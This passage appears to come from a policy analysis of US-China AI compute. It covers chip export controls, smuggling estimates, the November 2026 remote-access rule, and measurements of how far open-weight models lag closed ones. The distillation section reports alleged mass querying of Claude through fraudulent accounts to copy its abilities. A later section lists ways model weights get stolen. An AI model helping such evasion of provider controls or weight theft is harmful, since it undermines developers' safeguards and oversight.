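H200 sales could add far more. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, calculates that sales at the full American limit would raise China's processing power more than 250% above its projected level for 2026. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated the effect of selling the B30A, a faster chip that Nvidia was developing for China. The United States would obtain 31 times as much new compute as China in 2026 with no American exports and no smuggling, but less than four times as much with B30A sales. These ratios count only the compute added in one year, so B30A sales would change them more than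 they would change the gap in total compute.

How much of this compute arrives also depends on Beijing's import limits.

### Diverted chips

Nobody keeps a public count of smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s had entered China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of all the compute in China and 3% of the world's.

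Epoch AI estimated the amount of diverted compute in two ways. The first method added up the cases alleged in indictments and press investigations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations, chips that never arrived, and undetected cases. The last adjustment matters most. Epoch AI guessed that about a quarter of diverted compute is detected, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. This gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second method multiplied the number of sellers on China's gray market by the amount each one sells, and gave 700,000.

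The two results are close, but neither has much evidence behind it. In the first method, 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents come from two cases that were still allegations when Epoch AI published. In one, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of hardware. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. For the second method, Epoch AI borrowed much of its model from researchers at CNAS (2025). Their own median for 2024 was about 140,000 chips, in a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The publication ChinaTalk also built on the CNAS figure when it estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Agreement among these estimates is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right.

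In *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis used trade and supply-chain data instead. It reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. It says the countries that make AI chips have for years shipped significantly more of them than data centers outside China seem to contain. In public customs records, the value of the servers China reports importing from Taiwan is also 75 times what Taiwan reports sending to China. China records where a product was made, whereas Taiwan records where it ships the product, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia appears only in China's figures.

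That mismatch proves that servers pass through other countries, which is often legal. The customs category also includes ordinary servers that need no license. Nanos and colleagues therefore look at prices. The servers that China gets through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, about the price of a machine with eight of Nvidia's best chips and far more than an ordinary server. They estimate the trade visible in public statistics at about $11 billion or more in 2026. They also think even more chips reach China from the United States itself, but have published less evidence for this.

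China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with smuggling through Malaysia, but customs errors could explain some of it.

The estimates are fairly close when roughly converted to gigawatts. An Nvidia chip draws about 1.4 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling. Epoch AI's median of 466,000 smuggled chips by the end of 2025 would draw 0.7 to 0.9 gigawatts. If a $400,000 server holds eight chips, $11 billion buys another 220,000 chips, which would draw 0.3 to 0.4 gigawatts. The total is 1.0 to 1.3 gigawatts, somewhat below SemiAnalysis's figure.

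Smuggling on this scale narrows the compute gap. Chinese companies legally owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, and about 72% of the compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States, a gap of about 14 to 1. Adding the smuggled 3% to China's share reduces the gap to about 9 to 1. By the formula in the first section, that shortens China's model lag by only about two months. Leaks also limit how wide the gap can become. If 3% of the world's compute always leaked to China and the American share stayed at 72%, the gap could never exceed 24 to 1, even if China bought nothing legally and made no chips of its own.

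### Rented chips

For most of the period since 2022, Chinese companies could legally rent chips that they could not legally buy. BIS concluded in January 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the American law firm Wiley. Sales of the chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries have required a license since 2023, and BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement remained in force, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But a subsidiary in Malaysia, for example, could rent the same chips from a Malaysian company.

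The US government may have deliberately let Chinese companies rent computing power. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that renting let the government see what those companies were doing, kept customers for American cloud companies, and left the government the option of cutting off access later.

The amount of compute China rents is even less certain than the amount it smuggles. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two estimates of all the compute available to China, including Western cloud services. One analyst counted chips and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. Another estimated how much compute China's AI services would need and got 2.8 million, but warns that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. Epoch AI's figures imply that about 1.9 million are inside China, including smuggled chips. Subtracting that from the first estimate leaves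 roughly 800,000 that could be rented, but this is little better than a guess because the two figures were produced by different methods.

Much more compute is available to rent. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026), about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 were commercially available for rent. That is more than four times the compute China has at home.

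### The rule of November 2026

The rule that took effect on November 19 extends the controls to renting for the first time. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company now needs a license to supply advanced chips to a foreign data center if it knows the center will provide a "significant volume" of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The nationality of the ultimate parent company counts, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by renting through a foreign subsidiary. BIS will judge applications case by case.

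"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure BIS also uses for single chips. An H100 has about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s, far too few to train a leading model. Morrison Foerster explains that linked data centers count as one. The rule also applies if a data center starts with other customers and later takes on Chinese ones. Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

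BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that people see on shopping sites and social media. It reasoned that these do not pose the same threat to national security. But the exemption depends on how the chips are used, and the same chips can often train a language model, so someone will have to check what they are running.

The second part of the rule requires licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States can still send chips to their own data centers there if the supplier reports the shipments. BIS also says it may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for instance by restricting imports from them.

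The third part is chips that Chinese companies design and foreign factories make. TSMC could previously check whether certain Chinese designs were weak enough to fall outside the controls, but it must now presume that the affected customers' advanced chips need a license. AsiaOne's *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that TSMC halted these customers' unlicensed orders at 16 nanometers and below and will generally limit the customers to 28 and 40 nanometers. Until then, some Chinese AI chip designers could still use TSMC's 7-nanometer process. Estimates of smuggled Nvidia chips don't count this supply.

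Companies reacted quickly. According to press reports that Nanos and colleagues cite, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, data center operators with Chinese tenants tried to sell their chips, and banks paused related loans. Evidently, a few large suppliers can cut off a region within weeks if they fear the consequences of continuing to supply it.

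Data centers inside the United States remain a large gap in the rule. The Carnegie Endowment notes that selling chips to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent. Chinese companies can still legally build data centers there and use them from abroad, according to Nanos and colleagues. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would give BIS explicit authority over remote access.

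### Megaspeed

The Megaspeed case is an example of slow enforcement. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit research group that investigates illicit trade, cites press reports that Megaspeed was Southeast Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware, with $4.6 billion worth by 2025. Those imports included at least 136,000 processors, but when Nvidia catalogued Megaspeed's data centers, it found the equivalent of only about 86,000. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 or so as allegedly diverted.

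On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department announced that it was adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Its Bureau of Industry and Security will by default refuse licenses to supply them. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the government cited a "significant risk" of diversion and did not say that any had occurred. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

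The listing stops future purchases but does not bring back any chips that have already gone to China. It also came late. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS, and that the listing then stalled for months even though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others wanted it.

### What policy can change, and when

Rhodium Group compares two scenarios, one with deals with Beijing and one with strict enforcement. It estimates that strict enforcement would double the compute gap in 2027, from 6:1 to 12:1. By 2030 the gap could be anywhere from 3:1 to 17:1, depending on American policy and Chinese chipmaking.

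Inverting the ratios makes the effect of each variable easier to see. This table gives the compute available to Chinese companies for every 100 units in the United States.

| | Strict enforcement | Deals with China | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8 | 14 | 6 |
| 2030, slow Chinese chipmaking | 6 | 20 | 14 |
| 2030, fast Chinese chipmaking | 20 | 33 | 13 |

In 2027, American policy matters most because Chinese factories cannot yet expand enough to make a difference. By 2030, American policy and Chinese chipmaking have about the same effect. Deals with Washington add 13 or 14 units, and so does fast chipmaking. (The original ratios are rounded, so small differences are not meaningful.) Rhodium Group calls Chinese chipmaking the dominant variable in the later years of strict enforcement. That is true in this scenario because enforcement has by then cut off most other supply, and fast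 chipmaking adds 14 units to the 6 China would otherwise have.

China has 20 units of compute in two cases, one with deals and slow chipmaking and the other with strict enforcement and fast chipmaking. In the first, most of the compute depends on American permission, which Washington could withdraw in a crisis. In the second, China makes nearly all of its own, so Washington has little left to withhold. The leverage in the first case is the best argument for selling or renting chips to China, but it exists only if Beijing lets its companies become dependent on them. That is doubtful, because Beijing has refused most H200s.

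### Whether enforcement can last for decades

American policy has been least stable on what China may buy. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the H200 decision of January 2026 as a move from strict exclusion toward managed access. Ten months later, the same administration issued its strictest rule on compute. These reversals happened without a presidential election, and a gap of thirty years would have to last through seven or eight of them.

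The November rule is a regulation, so a later administration could replace it more easily than it could undo a law. Support for enforcement also varies within the administration. BIS, which has to enforce the rule, stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. If the officials at the Treasury and the Council leave, BIS may no longer be under pressure to enforce it.

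Industry pressure to loosen export controls is more constant than any official's support for them. Chip companies, cloud companies and data center owners lose money when the US government refuses a sale, while the benefits of refusal are spread over the whole country and are hard to see. The pressure will probably grow when the chip shortage ends, because Nvidia will no longer be able to sell the same chips elsewhere.

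China can also retaliate. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule that extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by companies on its lists, which would have made it harder for a listed company to get around the restrictions by setting up a new firm. China then announced broad controls on rare earths, metals that American factories need. Under a truce in November, China suspended those controls and BIS suspended its rule for a year. Rhodium Group thinks Washington will probably follow an inconsistent course between the group's two scenarios, partly because it fears retaliation. The threat may weaken if the United States and its allies develop other sources of these metals.

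Enforcement depends on other governments too. American officials cannot search a warehouse in Malaysia without Malaysia's permission, and customs records help only if the countries that keep them share them. The November rule's threats against countries that tolerate evasion may win their cooperation for a while. But each country can weigh American penalties against what it would earn from Chinese customers, and its choice may change over several decades.

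### Checks built into chips

Location checks, which time a chip's replies to servers in known places, could make enforcement depend less on foreign customs officers. A signal in an optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if a signal from a server in Kuala Lumpur takes 10 milliseconds to reach a chip and come back, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away and can't be in China. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require location checks on exported AI chips.

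These checks would help most with the main weakness in the smuggling estimates, that most diversion may never be detected. If 50,000 chips stopped responding, BIS could start investigating within days instead of waiting for someone to count the servers in a data center. But the checks wouldn't recover the missing chips, and a smuggled chip would keep working unless it also had a way to shut itself down.

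Location checks don't prevent remote access, since a rented chip is where its owner says it is. To control remote access, governments need to know who the customers are and how much compute they use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers identity checks by cloud companies feasible in the near term, but says the hard part is coordinating them across providers. Each company sees only its own share of what a customer rents.

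Chips could also count their own computations. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track its operations, but engineers designed them to find faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's internal software. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Any meter could be defeated, so Ansari proposes that tampering should at least leave evidence, as it does with the seals that nuclear inspectors use.

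Five to eight years is a short wait compared with a gap of several decades, and data centers will have replaced most of today's chips by then. But the checks might reduce legal sales. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 could be tracked or shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that it could, but a law requiring tracking would confirm Beijing's suspicion and give Chinese companies another reason to buy from Huawei. American law could not require the checks in Huawei's chips, so the checks would cover a smaller share of China's compute as its own production grew.

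## Whether fewer chips mean weaker models

The United States has six to fourteen times as much compute as China, depending on the estimate and what it includes. Yet the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. This is partly because AI improves so fast that even a large advantage in compute gives only a short lead. Chinese developers can also build on a great deal of work that American companies have already paid for.

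### From a ratio to a number of months

The formula in the first section gives a model lag of ln *R* / ln *g* years, where *R* is the compute gap and *g* is the yearly growth factor. This lag is how long ago the leader had the follower's present compute.

| Yearly growth | Compute gap of 3 to 1 | 6 to 1 | 12 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 6 months | 9 months | 13 months |
| 4-fold | 10 months | 16 months | 1.8 years |
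| 2-fold | 1.6 years | 2.6 years | 3.6 years |
| 1.5-fold | 2.7 years | 4.4 years | 6.1 years |

The tenfold rate includes better methods as well as more chips, so it is the right one to use if both sides know the same methods. The fourfold rate is roughly how fast the largest training runs have grown since 2018.

The slower rates matter for a gap meant to last decades. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the growth in the cost of leading models at 2 to 3.5 times a year. Five years at those rates would multiply the cost by between 32 and 525, so growth must eventually slow. If the leader has 12 times the follower's compute, a slowdown from fourfold to 1.5-fold annual growth would lengthen the follower's lag from under two years to about six, even if that ratio stayed the same. Anyone who tracked only the lag would wrongly conclude that the controls had become more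 effective.

### When the two sides use compute differently

The formula assumes that both sides turn compute into ability equally well. If the follower gets *e* times as much out of each chip, the lag falls to ln(*R*/*e*) / ln *g*. For a gap of 12 to 1 and tenfold growth, an *e* of 3 cuts the lag from thirteen months to seven.

Coming second makes a high *e* easier to reach. A leading laboratory spends much of its compute on failed experiments, while a follower can read about the successful one and run only that. A follower can also download an open-weight model and continue training it, or distill a closed one. A shortage of chips gives laboratories an incentive to find methods that use less compute. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in November 2026 that the company's computing efficiency was rising fast every year, according to TMTPost's *腾讯：可能需要更长时间才能推出下一个版本模型* (2026).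 But the leader can adopt any such method it hears about, so a method raises *e* only while the leader lacks it.

Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute next to each model's score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Several pairs of models have similar scores but were trained with very different amounts of compute. The last column gives the lag that the formula predicts with tenfold growth. Moonshot is the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models.

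| More compute | Less compute | Ratio | Scores | Actual lag | Predicted lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 8 to 1 | 142.0 and 142.2 | 3 months | 11 months |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | 11 to 1 | 150.0 and 148.2 | 6 months | 13 months |
| xAI's Grok 4 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 120 to 1 | 147.4 and 146.5 | 5 months | 25 months |

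Epoch AI marks the compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative. The 120 to 1 ratio probably reflects xAI's use of compute more than China's, because GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and scored higher with about an eighth of the compute. The figures also leave out failed experiments, and a distilled model benefits from the compute used to train its teacher. Even so, errors in the estimates are unlikely to explain all of the difference between three months and eleven.

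### How far behind Chinese models are

Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is a fair proxy for comparing China with the United States because the best open-weight models are Chinese, though Alibaba keeps some of its strong models closed.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model matched its score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published the model's parameters on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, even though Amazon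 has far more chips than Moonshot.

Lags are hard to extrapolate. Dborin used a similar chart in *Prediction* to forecast that a frontier-level open model would come out on December 3, 2026, but on that day Raschka found that the best open model was three months behind.

Other measurements use different tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures the length of task a model can complete, in terms of the time a skilled person would need. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers hacking, as does *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture in photographs. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates public tests from private ones, whose questions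 developers don't have.

| What the test measures | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 (Raschka) | 3 months |
| General ability, average from January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Length of tasks (Mozilla) | 4.4 months |
| Nine public tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4–6 months |
| Hacking, July 2026 (AISI) | 4–7 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 (Barry) | 6–7 months |
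| Furniture assembly, September 2026 (Epoch AI) | about 7 months |
| Eight private tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8–10 months |

The lag is longer on private tests, probably because developers can train for public ones or because public questions end up in the training data by accident. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, Nathan Lambert finds closed models more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, likewise describes Moonshot's Kimi K3 as close to the leaders on standard tests but brittle. (Anthropic competes with Moonshot.) Good models also become hard to tell apart on old tests. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?*, which sets the best result of each period at 100, gives DeepSeek V3 a score of 94.1 in December 2024 and OpenAI's GPT-4o 95.5. Because both scores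 were so close to the top, the two models could still have differed a good deal in ability.

The lag has been longer in hacking than on general tests. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests. In the first, models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. The second was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, and the most reliable American model did so in seven.

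These results were preliminary. The institutes also ran the American models without the filters that normally block such requests, so ordinary customers could not have got the same performance.

By December the best open-weight model had improved a lot. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Moonshot's October model with one that Anthropic released in June, on three new simulated networks. The two performed similarly, which suggests a lag of four or five months. Moonshot had deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

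All these measurements date a model from the day it becomes available, but American companies may have had equally good models in private for some time before that. If an American company keeps a new model to itself for three months and a Chinese company does so for one, a measured lag of three months means an actual lag of five. Nobody outside the companies knows how long these delays are, but Chinese companies probably release their models sooner because they are trying to catch up.

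Estimates of how efficiently Chinese developers use compute depend on how the lag between American and Chinese models is measured. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a three-month lag corresponds to an effective compute gap of only 1.8 to 1, and the nine-month lag on private tests to 5.6 to 1. Parrack put the actual compute ratio between a leading American laboratory and its Chinese counterpart at about 3.5 to 1. At that ratio, Chinese developers get about twice as much from their compute as American ones if the lag is three months, but less if it is nine. The ratio between single training runs has been wider. At the 11 to 1 between GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, Chinese developers would be about six times as efficient on the shorter lag and twice as efficient on the longer one.

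### What distillation explains

To distill a model, a developer sends it many questions, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model to reproduce them. Distillation saves the most in the later stages of training, when a model learns by practicing. Without it, a developer may have to have its model attempt a hard problem hundreds of times to get one correct solution. A stronger model can supply that solution for the price of an ordinary query.

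American companies distill their own large models into smaller ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model, which OpenAI and Anthropic forbid in their terms of service. By July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the output of Anthropic's Fable, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. On September 8, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation in an advisory, The Next Web reported. In November, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation in talks that July, calling it a standard technique. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called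 it one factor among several.

The best evidence for the American view is Kimi K3's uneven abilities. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model distilled from Claude would learn general skills and programming but little hacking. The Decoder points out that Kimi K3's results fit this pattern. They would also fit if Moonshot had put little effort into training the model to hack. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of having access to Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips. If that is true, less of Kimi K3's performance needs to be explained by distillation.

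The timing suggests that any copying from Fable came late in Kimi K3's training. According to Raschka, Claude Fable 5 became available around June 9, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16. Five weeks is long enough to improve a nearly finished model but too short to build one of that size.

The amount of copied text also suggests that it was used in the later stages of training. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange had 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the total would be 32 billion tokens. A leading model is trained on 15 trillion or more in the first stage, roughly 500 times as many.

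Chinese developers have also reached abilities that they could hardly have copied. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected security teams access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could find a way into software and build a complete attack by itself. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), could do the same about five months later. Zhipu could not buy access to Mythos Preview, and American models on public sale had filters against requests for such attacks, so Zhipu most likely trained much of this skill itself.

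Distillation probably explains some of how Chinese developers have caught up, but not most of it. If it doubles what they get from their compute, ending it would add 3.6 months to their lag (12 × ln 2 / ln 10).

American companies have made copying harder. Since September 2025 Anthropic has refused service to companies with majority owners in China, wherever the companies are based. OpenAI shows customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text, which would be more useful for training a copy. Companies also look for groups of accounts that send large numbers of similar questions. A determined copier can still buy access through a middleman and spread its questions over many accounts. The only complete defense is not to sell the model, but a company can't do that for long if it needs revenue to train the next one.

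### Building one model and serving many users

A chip shortage limits how widely a country can use AI more than it limits how good its best model is. A developer trains a model once and can take longer if chips are short, but running the model takes computing power every time someone uses it.

As a rule of thumb, training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and running it takes about two for each token it reads or writes. Serving a model has therefore taken as much computing as its main training run once it has handled three times as many tokens for users as it was trained on. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches that point at 45 trillion. China's National Data Administration put the country's total use at more than 30 trillion tokens a day in mid-2025. If one such model had handled all of it, serving would have used more computing than training by the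 end of the second day.

Efficient models can partly make up for having fewer chips. A test run that cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 cost $46 with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far in the test. A difference this large suggests that DeepSeek's model needs much less computing for each answer, but prices may not reflect the true cost of the chips.

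In November 2026, Tencent and Alibaba, two of China's largest cloud companies, said the shortage would slow them down. Lau said Tencent faced limits on both its own and its rented computing. He also said its next model would take longer to train (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). Alibaba's AI cloud revenue had grown by 53% over the year, but its chief executive said growth might slow to between 30% and 45% (Sean, 2026, *Alibaba Cloud*). EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) adds that Alibaba expects to return to its earlier pace in 2028 and that Zhipu has delayed its next model.

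Tencent and Alibaba spoke in the week the American rule on remote access took effect, so the delays they described were predictions. Both expect Chinese chips to fill the shortage. Caixin's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026) reports that Lau thinks domestic suppliers will catch up. Alibaba is already training its next Qwen model on chips it designed, according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026). But Wei Sun, a Counterpoint Research analyst cited by EconoTimes, thinks that Chinese chips can run some existing models but that training the best ones takes the most advanced processors.

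Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and the campaign against distillation. This is plausible. If strict enforcement doubled the compute gap, as in Rhodium Group's scenario for 2027, it would add 3.6 months to today's lag of three or four, for a total of about seven. Less distillation could add the other two, which would still leave the lag under a year.

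A shortage of chips for serving users can also weaken later models, because a company that cannot serve its customers earns less money for the next model and learns less from how people use the current one. Publishing a model's parameters lets others run it on their own chips, but those others then keep much of the revenue and feedback. Lambert expects closed laboratories to pull ahead by training directly on their users' reactions, which requires many users. He was surprised that these laboratories' greater compute had not already widened their lead, and he thinks the long-term outcome depends more on economics than on technical skill.

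### Whether models can stay secret for decades

A model is a file that can be copied. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte per parameter it takes up 2.8 terabytes. Hackers have taken some fifty terabytes from Pentagon servers, about 18 times as much. Copying Kimi K3 over an ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second would take about six hours. A company can limit how fast data leaves the servers that hold a model, as Anthropic began to do in 2025. A limit of a hundredth of the office connection's speed would stretch the copying to 26 days, which would give someone time to notice.

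Slow connections do not stop leaks or theft by people with authorized access. In 2023 Meta gave its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week anyone could download it. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centers while secretly working with Chinese companies. Researchers at RAND counted about 38 ways to steal a model's parameters, from bribing staff to tampering with hardware. A successful theft might never become public, since neither the thief nor the victim would gain by announcing it.

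However, a stolen model loses its value quickly. Suppose China's own work would leave it nine months behind. Stealing the best American model would eliminate the lag, but unless China could build on the model faster than before, it would be nine months behind again within nine months. To stay level for thirty years, China would have to steal almost every generation, which would take a permanent source inside a laboratory or a hole in the laboratory's security that nobody found. It would also need chips to run the stolen models. An occasional theft therefore does little to close the gap, though one could matter a great deal if AI had just taken over AI research.

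Keeping methods secret adds less to a leader's advantage than people might expect. Suppose that of the tenfold yearly growth, a factor of 4 comes from more chips and 2.5 from better methods. If the follower learns of each new method a year late, that adds just under five months (ln 2.5 / ln 10 years) to its lag. Keeping a method secret for a whole year would be hard, because researchers change employers often and competitors can study each new product. A company that shared nothing would also find it harder to hire people who want to publish.

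The US government has tried to restrict foreign access to models by law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it withdrew the models worldwide. By September it was selling a newer model to the public. The order shows that the government can cut off access to a model within days, but if it did so for years, American companies would lose most of their foreign business and many of their customers at home.

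It would also do nothing about the models that China publishes. AISI stresses that nobody can recall an open-weight model, since anyone may have a copy, and that anyone with a copy can remove its safeguards. Once Moonshot releases a model as good as an American one from three months earlier, that level of ability is permanently available to everyone, however well the American company guards its own weights. The United States could keep individual models secret for a long time, but it can keep an ability to itself only until someone else trains a model that has it, which for most abilities has recently taken less than a year.

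### What 2027 could show

The American rule on remote access is a useful test of how much chips matter. If the compute gap doubles in 2027 and the lag on private tests grows by three or four months, the formula works and chips are limiting Chinese models. If the lag stays the same despite the wider gap, Chinese developers are finding other ways to improve.

A simultaneous campaign against distillation makes the result harder to interpret. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing skills that American companies sell freely, such as programming, with skills that their filters block. If the lag grew only in the freely sold skills, that would suggest the loss of distillation was responsible. If it grew equally in both, the shortage of chips would be the better explanation.

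Alibaba's next Qwen model will show what a large Chinese company can train without Nvidia's chips. If the companies agreed, AISI and CAISI could correct for unreleased models by publishing when each company's internal models first reached a given score. If progress slows over the coming decades, the lag in months would grow even if the gap in ability stayed the same, so comparing the two sides' best models on the same private tests each year would be more informative.

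## What a divided AI world would look like for allies and other countries

The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for leading AI, and all fifty of the top-ranked models come from those two countries, according to CNAS figures that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. RAND estimates that the United States has 77% of the world's capacity and China 12%, which leaves 11% for everyone else. The United States therefore leads all its allies combined in compute by at least as much as it leads China. If all the countries other than the United States and China pooled their chips, their best model would be about ten months behind the American one, according to the formula from the first section. A single country with 1% of the world's compute would be almost two years behind.

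Nearly every government therefore has to get its AI from one or both of the two producers. AI services are built in layers, and the world could divide in three ways at each layer.

| Layer | Two closed blocs | One leader that grants access by rank | Overlapping stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Each bloc buys only from its own makers | Washington decides how many Nvidia chips each country gets | Countries buy from Nvidia, Huawei or both |
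| Data centers | Each bloc keeps out the other's companies | American companies run the largest sites, in countries Washington trusts | American, Chinese and local companies compete in the same country |
| Models | Each bloc blocks the other's models | The US government clears users for the best models in order of trust | People use closed American models alongside open-weight Chinese ones |
| Standards | Safety tests differ and software is incompatible | American tests and software become the default | Both sides accept some common rules, and models run on either side's chips |

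Parts of all three already exist. American and Chinese AI companies largely stay out of each other's markets, the US government ranks countries when it licenses chip exports, and most of the world can use models from both countries.

### How a supplier gains power over its customers

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, 2019) explains how trade can give one government power over others. Global networks tend to form around a few hubs, because new users gain most by joining where everyone else already is. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and shut others out (the "chokepoint effect").

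One of their examples is SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury began searching SWIFT's records for terrorist payments. In 2012 SWIFT cut off Iranian banks, under a European order and heavy American pressure.

AI has hubs too. When a foreign company rents chips from Amazon or sends questions to a model in an American data center, US authorities can demand records of that use or order the supplier to stop serving the company.

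### The June 2026 model controls

The US government first used export controls to cut off access to an AI model already in use in June 2026. On June 9, Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had filters against dangerous requests, including hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations that would use it to find and fix software flaws. Anthropic had also just offered the European Union access to Mythos after weeks of negotiations, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

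On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a license before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models worldwide but kept its older models available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

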